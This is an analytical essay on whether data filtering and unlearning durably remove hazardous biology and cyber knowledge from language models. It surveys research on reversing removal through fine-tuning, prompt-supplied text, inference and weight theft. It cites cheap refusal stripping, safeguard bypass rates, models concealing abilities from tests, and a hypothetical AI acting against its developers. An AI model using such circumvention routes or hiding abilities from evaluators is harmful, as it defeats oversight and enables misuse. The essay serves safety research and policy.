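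The reversal is weaker evidence than the shrinkage. Rosati and colleagues produced it by rewriting the unfiltered model to learn more slowly, which no attacker would want to do. Their own theory implies that a guarantee has to hold for the version of a model that learns fastest, so the fair comparison is between the fastest filtered model and the fastest unfiltered one. However, they reported a faster version only of the filtered model. That version caught up with the original unfiltered model on the questions used in training and stayed somewhat behind on the others. Filtering may therefore keep part of its advantage when both models learn as fast as they can.

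The experiment also gave the models the right answers to train on, so it does not measure how hard those answers would be to find.

But the result does weaken any claim that *Deep Ignorance* established a minimum number of steps. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models only in the form they had trained, and rewriting the weights takes little compute and no extra data. Rosati and colleagues recommend that researchers report which form of the model they attacked, which weights they trained, what training method they used and how much they tuned it.

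To guarantee that a safeguard is strong, a developer would have to show that no permitted attack can succeed within a given number of steps. This would require limiting the progress of every such attack at every step, and the guarantee would have to hold for every equivalent way of writing the weights. So far, Rosati and colleagues have proved a bound in the other direction. Under certain assumptions, they can calculate a number of steps that is enough for an attack to succeed, which is useful for showing that a safeguard is weak.

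## Which barriers around uranium are missing for model weights?

To turn diluted uranium back into HEU, a state must not only do the separative work but also have the uranium, an enrichment plant, and some way to keep inspectors from noticing or other governments from responding. Somebody who wants to restore a capability to a model may already have a copy that never lost it, can often find the missing knowledge in print, and can use computers that nobody inspects. Some of these differences matter less than they first appear to.

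### Copies of the original

When an operator dilutes a tonne of HEU, that tonne no longer exists as HEU, because its uranium-235 is now in the fuel. A developer who removes a capability from a model edits a copy, and the original file remains until someone deletes it. Anyone who has kept or stolen the original still has the capability and doesn't need fine-tuning to restore it.

Removing a capability from a model comes too late if the developer has already released the original weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), once an open-weight model has been stripped of its refusals, people repackage it 2.4 times on average, and these copies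 remain after the stripped model is taken down. The developer can publish an unlearned replacement, but nobody has to switch to it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls open release "one-directional", because a company can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one.

A developer therefore has to remove a capability before release, and then guard or destroy any complete version. Removing virology from one model still achieves little if people can download an equally capable model with that knowledge from another developer. Russia was in a similar position after 2013, having diluted 500 tonnes of HEU and kept the rest. But the rest was a limited stock under guard, whereas a single model file can supply everyone who wants it. Removal is most useful for a capability that no open-weight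 model has yet, and the benefit may not last long. Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

### Knowledge that is still in print

Nobody can download uranium-235, but the text a developer filters out of a model's training data is usually still available somewhere, because a model trained on public text can only have learned hazardous facts that were public or that it could infer from public ones. A user can find the filtered text and paste it into the prompt.

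O'Brien and colleagues tested how much this helps. They had a language model write multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the WMDP collection. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could already answer and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The model being tested saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

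The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed facts about the subject but not the ability to understand text about it. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when they were given the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes any text on the subject. Combining it with filtering therefore looked promising, but no defence or combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the model was also given the abstracts.

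O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right passage could read it directly, and the test's design supports this. A non-expert could answer the test questions from the abstract, so a high score shows only that the model can read about as well as a non-expert.

The reply is less convincing for work that draws on many sources. A model might find, translate and connect dozens of papers that its user couldn't understand, and a test with one abstract per question can't measure that. Rathi and Radford say a sufficiently capable model might learn a filtered skill from a few examples supplied by a search tool. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because the model would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give classifiers more text to check. That helps a company that runs the model itself, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave the classifiers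 out.

Scarcity is therefore a much weaker barrier for knowledge than for uranium, though a beginner may still not recognise which papers matter.

### Equipment that nobody inspects

Few organisations can enrich uranium, and inspectors monitor most enrichment plants. Fine-tuning runs on the same processors as other AI work, and the longest fine-tuning attacks in the paper *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50.

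That figure comes from a model with 6.9 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models are far bigger. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, both running and fine-tuning these models take substantial computing power and expertise, so misuse will probably come mainly from well-resourced groups. This barrier is lower once one group has shared a fine-tuned model, because others then need only computers powerful enough to run it.

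The lack of inspection may matter more than the low cost. An undeclared enrichment plant is suspicious because it has few uses. Data centres have so many uses that an inspector who knew where every processor was would still not know which ones were restoring a capability. Developers can't see this either, because once they release the weights they can no longer monitor the model or trace its misuse.

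Delay is also less useful without detection. If fine-tuning a model took months and nobody noticed, the attacker would lose only time and money.

### Proving that knowledge is gone

An instrument can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample, and a reading of 4.4 percent rules out weapons-grade material in that sample. No test of a model can rule out hazardous knowledge in the same way. A model that repeatedly answers hard questions correctly has the knowledge, but if it fails, the evaluator has learned only that those prompts didn't work.

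Che and colleagues note that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish their capability results as lower bounds and disclose how they tried to draw the capability out. It adds that testing should come before an open release, since the developer has no control afterwards, and that outside evaluators need the resources to run their own tests.

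*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves, within a mathematical model of testing, that a system with an ability can behave exactly like one without it. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model isn't concealing it. Unlearning creates much the same difficulty without deliberate concealment, because it trains a model to answer as a model without the knowledge would.

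Two tests of the same model can support opposite conclusions about whether hazardous knowledge has been removed. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reduced the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, by 91.4 percent. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the model's score fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 percent. An evaluator who ran only the first test might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, when the model had mostly learned to refuse.

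Even a score at the level of guessing can mislead if nobody has checked what a model that never learned the material would score. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) studies a related problem, deleting particular documents from a fine-tuned model. A common test checks whether the model treats the deleted documents differently from documents it was never trained on. A score of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the two groups, which auditors usually take as evidence of forgetting.

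Gulati and Wunder ran this test on models they had retrained without the documents, so the correct score was about 0.5. Across two document collections and two models, the average scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.474. When they replaced the comparison documents for one pairing with a better-matched set, its score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. The test had apparently been detecting a difference between the two sets of documents, not anything the model retained from fine-tuning.

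The same caution applies to WMDP, where a model can score above 25 percent on the biology questions just by favouring long answers. A better reference would be the score of a similar model pretrained without the hazardous text, but for a large model, getting that score would mean paying for a second pretraining run.

Evaluators with access to the weights can also examine a model's internal representations. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) does this and finds that some models pass the usual tests while still holding traces of the removed data. Such traces are good evidence that removal was incomplete, but their absence is weaker evidence of safety, because Rosati and colleagues' one-weight example contained no information about the answer and still learned it in a single step.

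A system can score well on a measure of forgetting without removing anything from the weights that write its answers. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose a method for deleting user data in which the original model still drafts every answer. The system compares each draft's probability under the original and unlearned models, then rejects drafts that appear to contain the deleted material. On their measure of forgetting, it came close to a model retrained without the data. This may be acceptable for a company that runs the whole system itself, but anyone with the original weights could skip the rejection step.

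This gap matters most to outsiders, such as regulators, who must decide whether to rely on a developer's claim. With filtering, they could inspect the training text and the filter, much as the American monitors measured what went into the Russian pipes. But they still wouldn't know what the model had learned from the remaining text.

### Useful knowledge with harmful uses

Uranium has overlapping uses too, since reactors and weapons both depend on uranium-235. But weapons need a higher concentration of it, and an operator can lower the concentration while keeping all the uranium-235 for fuel. The uranium-238 that makes up most of the fuel doesn't help anyone who needs a high concentration of uranium-235. Knowledge has no concentration that a developer could lower in this way, so removing a hazardous fact from a model also removes it for people with a legitimate use for it.

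Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge. A developer can often identify the documents that teach a fact, but a capability may have no such documents. In their example, a model rebuilds security exploits from basic programming concepts. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove those concepts, which would make the model much less useful to programmers.

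Removing hazardous knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new situations. The same details are appropriate for a security professional but dangerous in other people's hands, and a developer can't check who is using released weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists defensive work as a benefit of open release, because defenders can run the models on their own systems to look for flaws and respond to attacks.

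The experiments in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* fit this account. Unlearning lowered the cybersecurity score substantially only in configurations where the model's general MMLU score also fell, including one on the small model Granite-4.2-3B. The experiments tested a single method on small models, so they don't prove that the two kinds of knowledge are inseparable.

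Filtering looks easier in biology than in cybersecurity. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* did no measurable damage to general ability, although standard tests might miss lost specialist knowledge. Overlap between hazardous and useful knowledge is a serious obstacle in cybersecurity but perhaps manageable in some parts of biology.

Even where the subjects can be separated, a filter may miss some of the text that matters. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for text about a subject, which isn't quite the same as text that improves a model's ability in it. Some influential passages may seem unrelated to the subject and pass through.

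### Inferring what was removed

If a removed fact follows from two others that the model still knows, a model that reasons well enough can work it out. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove one of those two facts as well, or weaken the model's reasoning. Casper and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from pieces of information in their training text. They list as open questions whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter has approved, and whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

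In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much of a withheld skill models learn anyway. Their most detailed experiments used chess, where software can verify whether a move is legal. They trained models to predict the next move in recorded games, but removed the training signal from the positions, about 7 percent of the total, where the player to move was in check. A player in check must make a move that ends the threat to the king.

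A model with 64 million weights failed to properly learn the chess rule that a check has to be answered. It gave about half of its probability to moves that would have been legal only if the king had not been in check. But among the legal replies, its top choice matched the move played in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for a fully trained model and 30 percent by chance. Models trained only on games without checks did nearly as well as fully trained models on the same kind of comparison. They had learned from ordinary play which replies were good, and mainly lacked the rule itself.

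The chess models learned that rule quickly. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training signal late in training, the models reached the target level with less than 1 percent of the tokens that a new model of the same size needed. If some preparatory training steps are included, the figure is 3.1 to 7.5 percent.

Marosi and Antal also tested whether the partly trained models had simply become quick to learn anything about chess. They taught the models a scrambled rule, which used a fixed shuffle to replace each correct move with another. The true and scrambled rules were equally hard for a new model to learn. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the true one, so what they had learned from the rest of the games helped specifically with the true rule.

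### More capable models

Marosi and Antal describe how far a model falls behind on a withheld skill with a ratio:

odds of a correct answer with some examples withheld / odds with all examples = (*f* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*)

Here *f* is the share of the skill's examples that remain in training, and *τ* measures how much the other text teaches the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. In chess, *τ* fell from about 0.15 to 0.014 as the models became better at predicting everything else. With all the chess examples removed (*f* = 0), the odds therefore fell from about 13 percent of a fully trained model's odds to about 1.4 percent, so models that were better in general lagged further behind on the withheld skill.

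The lag also took less training to close as models advanced. Marosi and Antal measured general progress by how well a normally trained model at the same stage would perform the skill. Beyond a certain point, each time that model's odds of success rose by a factor of about 2.7, the number of tokens needed to teach the withheld skill fell about tenfold in chess and ordinary web text, and about fourfold in a notation for molecules. This accounts for two seemingly conflicting findings by Rathi and Radford, that filtering set their larger models back further and that these models needed proportionally less fine-tuning to recover.

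The same pattern appeared in models with 7 billion weights. Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal for the names of capital cities, then restored it at six stages of pretraining in two separate runs. When the signal was restored at any of the three earliest stages, neither model reached the target within the test. At the last three stages, one model needed 15, 11 and 1.8 percent of the tokens a new model needed, and the other needed 22, 12 and 1.1 percent. The capitals had remained visible in the text throughout, so the models may have absorbed some of them directly instead of inferring them.

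A second experiment was closer to ordinary filtering. Marosi and Antal removed 97 percent of the text about Rust, a programming language, and later resumed training on unfiltered text. When they resumed, 18 percent of the model's Rust programs compiled, meaning they could be translated into a form a computer can run, compared with 45 percent for an unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13 percent of the model's training tokens, the figures were 37 and 41 percent. The equivalent share in *Deep Ignorance* was only 0.06 percent, so the recovery doesn't contradict the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues reported. But it suggests that such a short test is weak evidence of how much a model would recover with longer training.

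Among models that scored close to the minimum on a withheld skill, the test score correctly predicted which of two would be easier to teach only 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. The measure of general progress did so 85 percent of the time. Two models with similarly low scores may therefore differ greatly in how easily someone can teach them the skill.

Marosi and Antal also found good reasons to keep using filtering. Chess models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it, although the advantage was smaller or absent in a test of English grammar. Learning one part of a skill also didn't always bring back the rest. When they taught a model to answer checks by knights, which a player can't block, it got much better at those positions but no better at positions where blocking was the only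 legal reply. A hazardous project that depends on many separate skills might need separate training for each.

A broader filter can also give a model less material from which to infer a missing skill. Removing the training signal for related chess positions, in which a careless move would expose the king, reduced the estimated contribution of the remaining games by 63 percent, compared with at most 33 percent for unrelated positions. In a real subject, however, legitimate users often need the related material, so making a skill harder to infer this way also removes more of what they need.

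It is less clear whether size alone makes a model easier to teach. Marosi and Antal trained models with 20 to 300 million weights without text on astronomy, Rust or Chinese. The share of text needed to recover half the lost accuracy showed no trend with size. Among the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied, larger ones needed a larger share. General progress is a better predictor than size of how hard a model is to teach, but all of this evidence comes from harmless subjects and from models with at most 7 billion weights. Rathi and Radford suspect that filtering could become less effective again in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that every filter misses.

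## When is a removal that can be reversed still useful?

A person can reverse a removal by fine-tuning only if they have the model's weights or the owner's permission to train them. A method that fails within a few steps of fine-tuning on a downloaded model can therefore work well on one that stays on its developer's computers. How much protection a removal adds also depends on the user's money and skill, and on what the other safeguards would have stopped anyway.

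### Customers of a closed model

A customer of a closed model can only send it text, and has to get past its refusals and the developer's classifiers to get hazardous information from it. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Those who succeed gain little if the model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

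Even ordinary unlearning helps with a closed model, because prompts usually recover much less of the removed knowledge than fine-tuning does, and customers can't fine-tune the model unless the company offers this as a service. Some companies do, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who used such a service to remove a closed model's refusals. But the company can inspect the training text a customer sends and apply unlearning again after the fine-tuning.

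Tampering tests are also useful for models that nobody plans to release. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier work arguing that a model probably lacks a capability if many different attacks on its weights fail to bring it out. Such results are stronger evidence than a list of failed jailbreaks, and a developer could use them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable.

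A closed model's weights can also be stolen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers. Thieves could do anything with the model that users of an open-weight model can, so filtering would protect more than unlearning.

### Users of an open-weight model

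The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, groups people who might misuse an open-weight model by their resources. Ordinary users run the model unmodified and rely on published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can retrain all of its weights and build other software around it. The best-resourced actors have data, expertise and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

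For ordinary users of an open-weight model, removing a hazardous capability works much as it does for customers of a closed model, but it matters more because they can turn off the filters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends supplying filters, since they prevent accidents and stop some unsophisticated misuse. Ordinary users can also easily find a model whose refusals someone else has removed. Researchers cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 in computing.

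Removing refusals makes a model more likely to answer questions on every subject. Restoring knowledge to a filtered model takes training text on each missing subject, so if virology was filtered out, a copy with its refusals removed would still lack that knowledge. Many people find refusals annoying and have innocent reasons to remove them, while far fewer want to restore specialist knowledge of viruses. A restored copy will therefore probably take longer to appear than one without refusals. Once someone publishes a restored copy, ordinary users can download it too.

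The UK AI Security Institute estimates that a skilled group can undo unlearning in minutes, so it hardly slows them. Filtering is a bigger obstacle, especially for people who know computing well but know little about the hazardous subject, because they would struggle to judge whether the retrained model's answers are right.

A skilled group can also wait for a competitor's model that still has the capability. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

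Removal adds almost nothing against a state or company that can train its own model. Such a developer can leave the hazardous text in its own training data, or fine-tune another developer's open model and save most of the cost of pretraining. Filtering the open model's training data would reduce that saving only slightly. A state with an enrichment plant gets a similar head start when it buys reactor fuel.

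Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and by how much this adds to what people can already get from other models and tools. Under the first test, unlearning counts for almost nothing. That test is sensible for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but unlearning still has some value in a model that passes, because most users will never fine-tune it and unlearning takes few resources.

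### The case for removing knowledge

Roger's 2024 essay makes a case for removal that does not depend on open-weight models. It considers both people who misuse a model and a future AI system that acts against its developers. If a developer removed facts that are very hard to rediscover, such a system would lack them even if nobody could follow its reasoning. The system might rediscover other facts by thinking for long enough, but removing them would still help because a developer who monitored its written reasoning might notice it working them out.

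Neither threat requires anyone to fine-tune the weights, so Roger cares less about how slowly a model relearns the facts than about whether they are gone. Existing unlearning methods do badly by this standard, as Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments showed. Roger is more hopeful about filtering, but warns that a large model might guess the missing facts and that tests on small models would not fully reveal the problem. He also concedes that some abilities cannot reasonably be removed, that their number will grow as AI systems improve, and that the approach would fail against a radically superintelligent system.

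The main objection to removing dangerous abilities is that most of them are also useful. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning cannot fully control what a model can do, and think it is best suited to privacy. A company asked to delete a person's data can identify the records, but it can rarely identify all the data behind a capability. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model that has lost one route to a harmful substance may find another.

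The objection also applies to capabilities with legitimate uses. A doctor has to know which drug combinations are dangerous, and a poisoner could use the same knowledge. Even the ability to follow instructions accurately is as useful to a criminal as to anyone else. If a developer removed every capability with a harmful use, the model would no longer be useful.

This argument is convincing against removing broad abilities, but much weaker against removing specialist facts that few legitimate users need, which is what Roger mainly proposes. The two sides disagree more about how much of the danger comes from such facts than about principle. So far the evidence favours removal more in biology than in cybersecurity.

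### Hard limits or judgement?

*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should stop treating limits on capability as a by-product of alignment. The paper defines alignment as making a model follow human intentions and values, which depend on context. An answer that suits a classroom may be illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control would set limits that apply in every context, such as never giving anyone detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

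They propose enforcing these limits in the training data, the model's weights, and the software that checks inputs and outputs. They want developers to use all three because each has a weakness. Filtering the training data, for example, requires catching nearly all the relevant text, while unlearning, which changes the weights, can work from an incomplete set of examples but is less likely to remove the capability.

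Separating the goal of limiting a model's capabilities from the goal of teaching it to follow people's intentions would make failures easier to diagnose. Safety training often makes models slightly less capable and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that the capability limits cause most of this damage and that teaching models to follow intentions causes little. This would be hard to check because current training methods mix the two so thoroughly.

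Calling these limits "absolute" may overstate their reliability, as their proponents partly acknowledge. The limits are absolute as goals, but the methods that enforce them can fail. Absolute limits also suit only a few capabilities. Vaccine researchers need much of virology, so for most of the field, someone still has to decide who may use the knowledge and for what.

Casper and colleagues think developers of open-weight models can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". This goal is hard to reconcile with an absolute limit, but it fits the evidence on reversal better than any stronger claim would. "Sufficiently" is vague, however, so a developer who claims that a safeguard is sufficient should specify which attackers it is supposed to stop and how much they can spend.

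Casper and colleagues want research on training data and tamper resistance to continue, and they do not conclude that removal is pointless. They also want models to be tested with malicious fine-tuning and released in stages, and they want better ways to trace modified models. Roger hopes to remove facts completely, while Casper and colleagues have a modest aim for open models. These goals are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of access.

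### Supplying the knowledge only to trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues suggest how a closed model could keep some of the benefits of knowledge that its developer has filtered out. The developer pretrains the model without the hazardous text and keeps documents on the subject in a separate database. When a trusted user asks a question, the system can look up relevant passages and give them to the model, but it doesn't do this for other users.

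A filtered model can still use text about the filtered subject when it appears in the prompt. This is a weakness in an open-weight model, but an advantage when a company hosts the model and controls who gets the text from its database. The company can withdraw a user's access immediately, without further training. Someone who stole only the weights would get a model that had never learned the subject.

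O'Brien and colleagues made this proposal in a footnote and did not test it. A model that never learned virology may be bad at choosing which documents to look up. A developer also could not combine the proposal with circuit breaking, which would stop the model from using the documents even for trusted users.

Another option is to put the knowledge in removable weights. Roland and colleagues describe training separate models for different groups of users as ideal but too expensive, and their modular method approximates it. Four modules give 16 versions of the model, and a vetted biosecurity laboratory could use one that includes virology. Because that version was trained on virology, it should be better at the subject than a model that has to look everything up, but a thief could take the complete weights.

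Anthropic, which collaborated on the method, has not used it in any of its Claude models and is unsure whether it ever will. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. Anthropic also acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes to leave the knowledge in the model and control when the model uses it. Training teaches the model to refuse hazardous questions unless its reply begins with a special marker. The provider's software adds the marker, and the model still refuses if a user pastes it into a prompt. This takes much less work than removal and may be adequate for a closed model, but it gives no protection once somebody has the weights, because that person can add the marker too.

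Offering different levels of access is harder with an open-weight model than with a closed one. With some methods, the developer releases a basic model and gives extra weights only to approved users. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding weights defeats the purpose of an open release, and that distributing them securely becomes impractical as models grow or access levels multiply. An approved user could also leak the extra weights. The provider of a closed model can keep the extra weights on its own computers.

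All these arrangements depend on knowing whom to trust. A company can check a university laboratory or an established security firm fairly easily. An independent researcher, or a student in a country where the company has no staff, may be unable to prove a legitimate purpose and would then lose access that an unfiltered model would have given them. People with access to an approved account could also misuse it.

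### What developers disclose

OpenAI has given the clearest public account of this kind of safeguard in an open-weight model. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes its documentation for gpt-oss: "we filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. OpenAI reused a filter it had developed for GPT-4o, a closed model. It also fine-tuned gpt-oss adversarially before release and published the results. Later researchers nevertheless cite the model as a case where filtering did not work.

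In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models on the remaining data. Filtering preserved the models' useful abilities and reduced their advantage over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third, a much weaker effect than in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiment does not establish what data Anthropic removes before training the models it sells.

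Anthropic has published more about its other safeguards for those models. The public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes protections meant to keep the models from helping with these weapons. It leaves out proprietary information, details that could help an attacker, and analyses that Anthropic had not finished.

Google DeepMind and Meta have reported investigating filters, according to the UK AI Security Institute, but the details and effectiveness of their methods are not public. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Biderman attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

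Companies have a good reason to keep some details of a removal secret, since a list of the documents a filter removed would show an attacker what to read. That doesn't justify withholding everything. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code and models but not the text they had filtered out. A company could publish how much text it removed, how often its filter made mistakes and how much fine-tuning it took to restore the knowledge, without releasing anything hazardous.

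Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, has adopted a more cautious release process. It first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withhold the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, also calls testing by adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before open release. Its description of the GLM-5.3 release mentions only "safety evaluations", so it is unclear whether Z.AI took that step.

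### Official assessments

Official bodies have mostly favoured better testing over a ban on open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. The agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and act if their capabilities grew. These models have advanced a great deal since then, so the 2024 conclusion is a poor guide to whether restrictions are justified now.

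The UK AI Security Institute considers it especially important for open-weight models to reduce risk by curating the training data and to measure it through audits with full access to the weights. It describes these ratings as its technical staff's best guesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes data curation as a leading method for making models resist harmful changes, and says that a worst-case assessment must include malicious fine-tuning.

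The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering promising, especially for broad fields of knowledge. It is less positive about unlearning, and it describes fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard an open-weight model. It warns that a series of releases can greatly increase risk even if each looks acceptable by itself.

These bodies agree closely because they draw on much of the same research. All three cite the tenfold advantage for filtering that *Deep Ignorance* reported, and several of that paper's authors worked at the UK institute. The bodies' agreement therefore gives little independent support for the figure. All three assessments also came before October 2026, when Rosati and colleagues questioned what the experiment had shown.

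The UK AI Security Institute's later paper, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), is more cautious. The institute notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's weights. For the protein models it tested, it judged filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".
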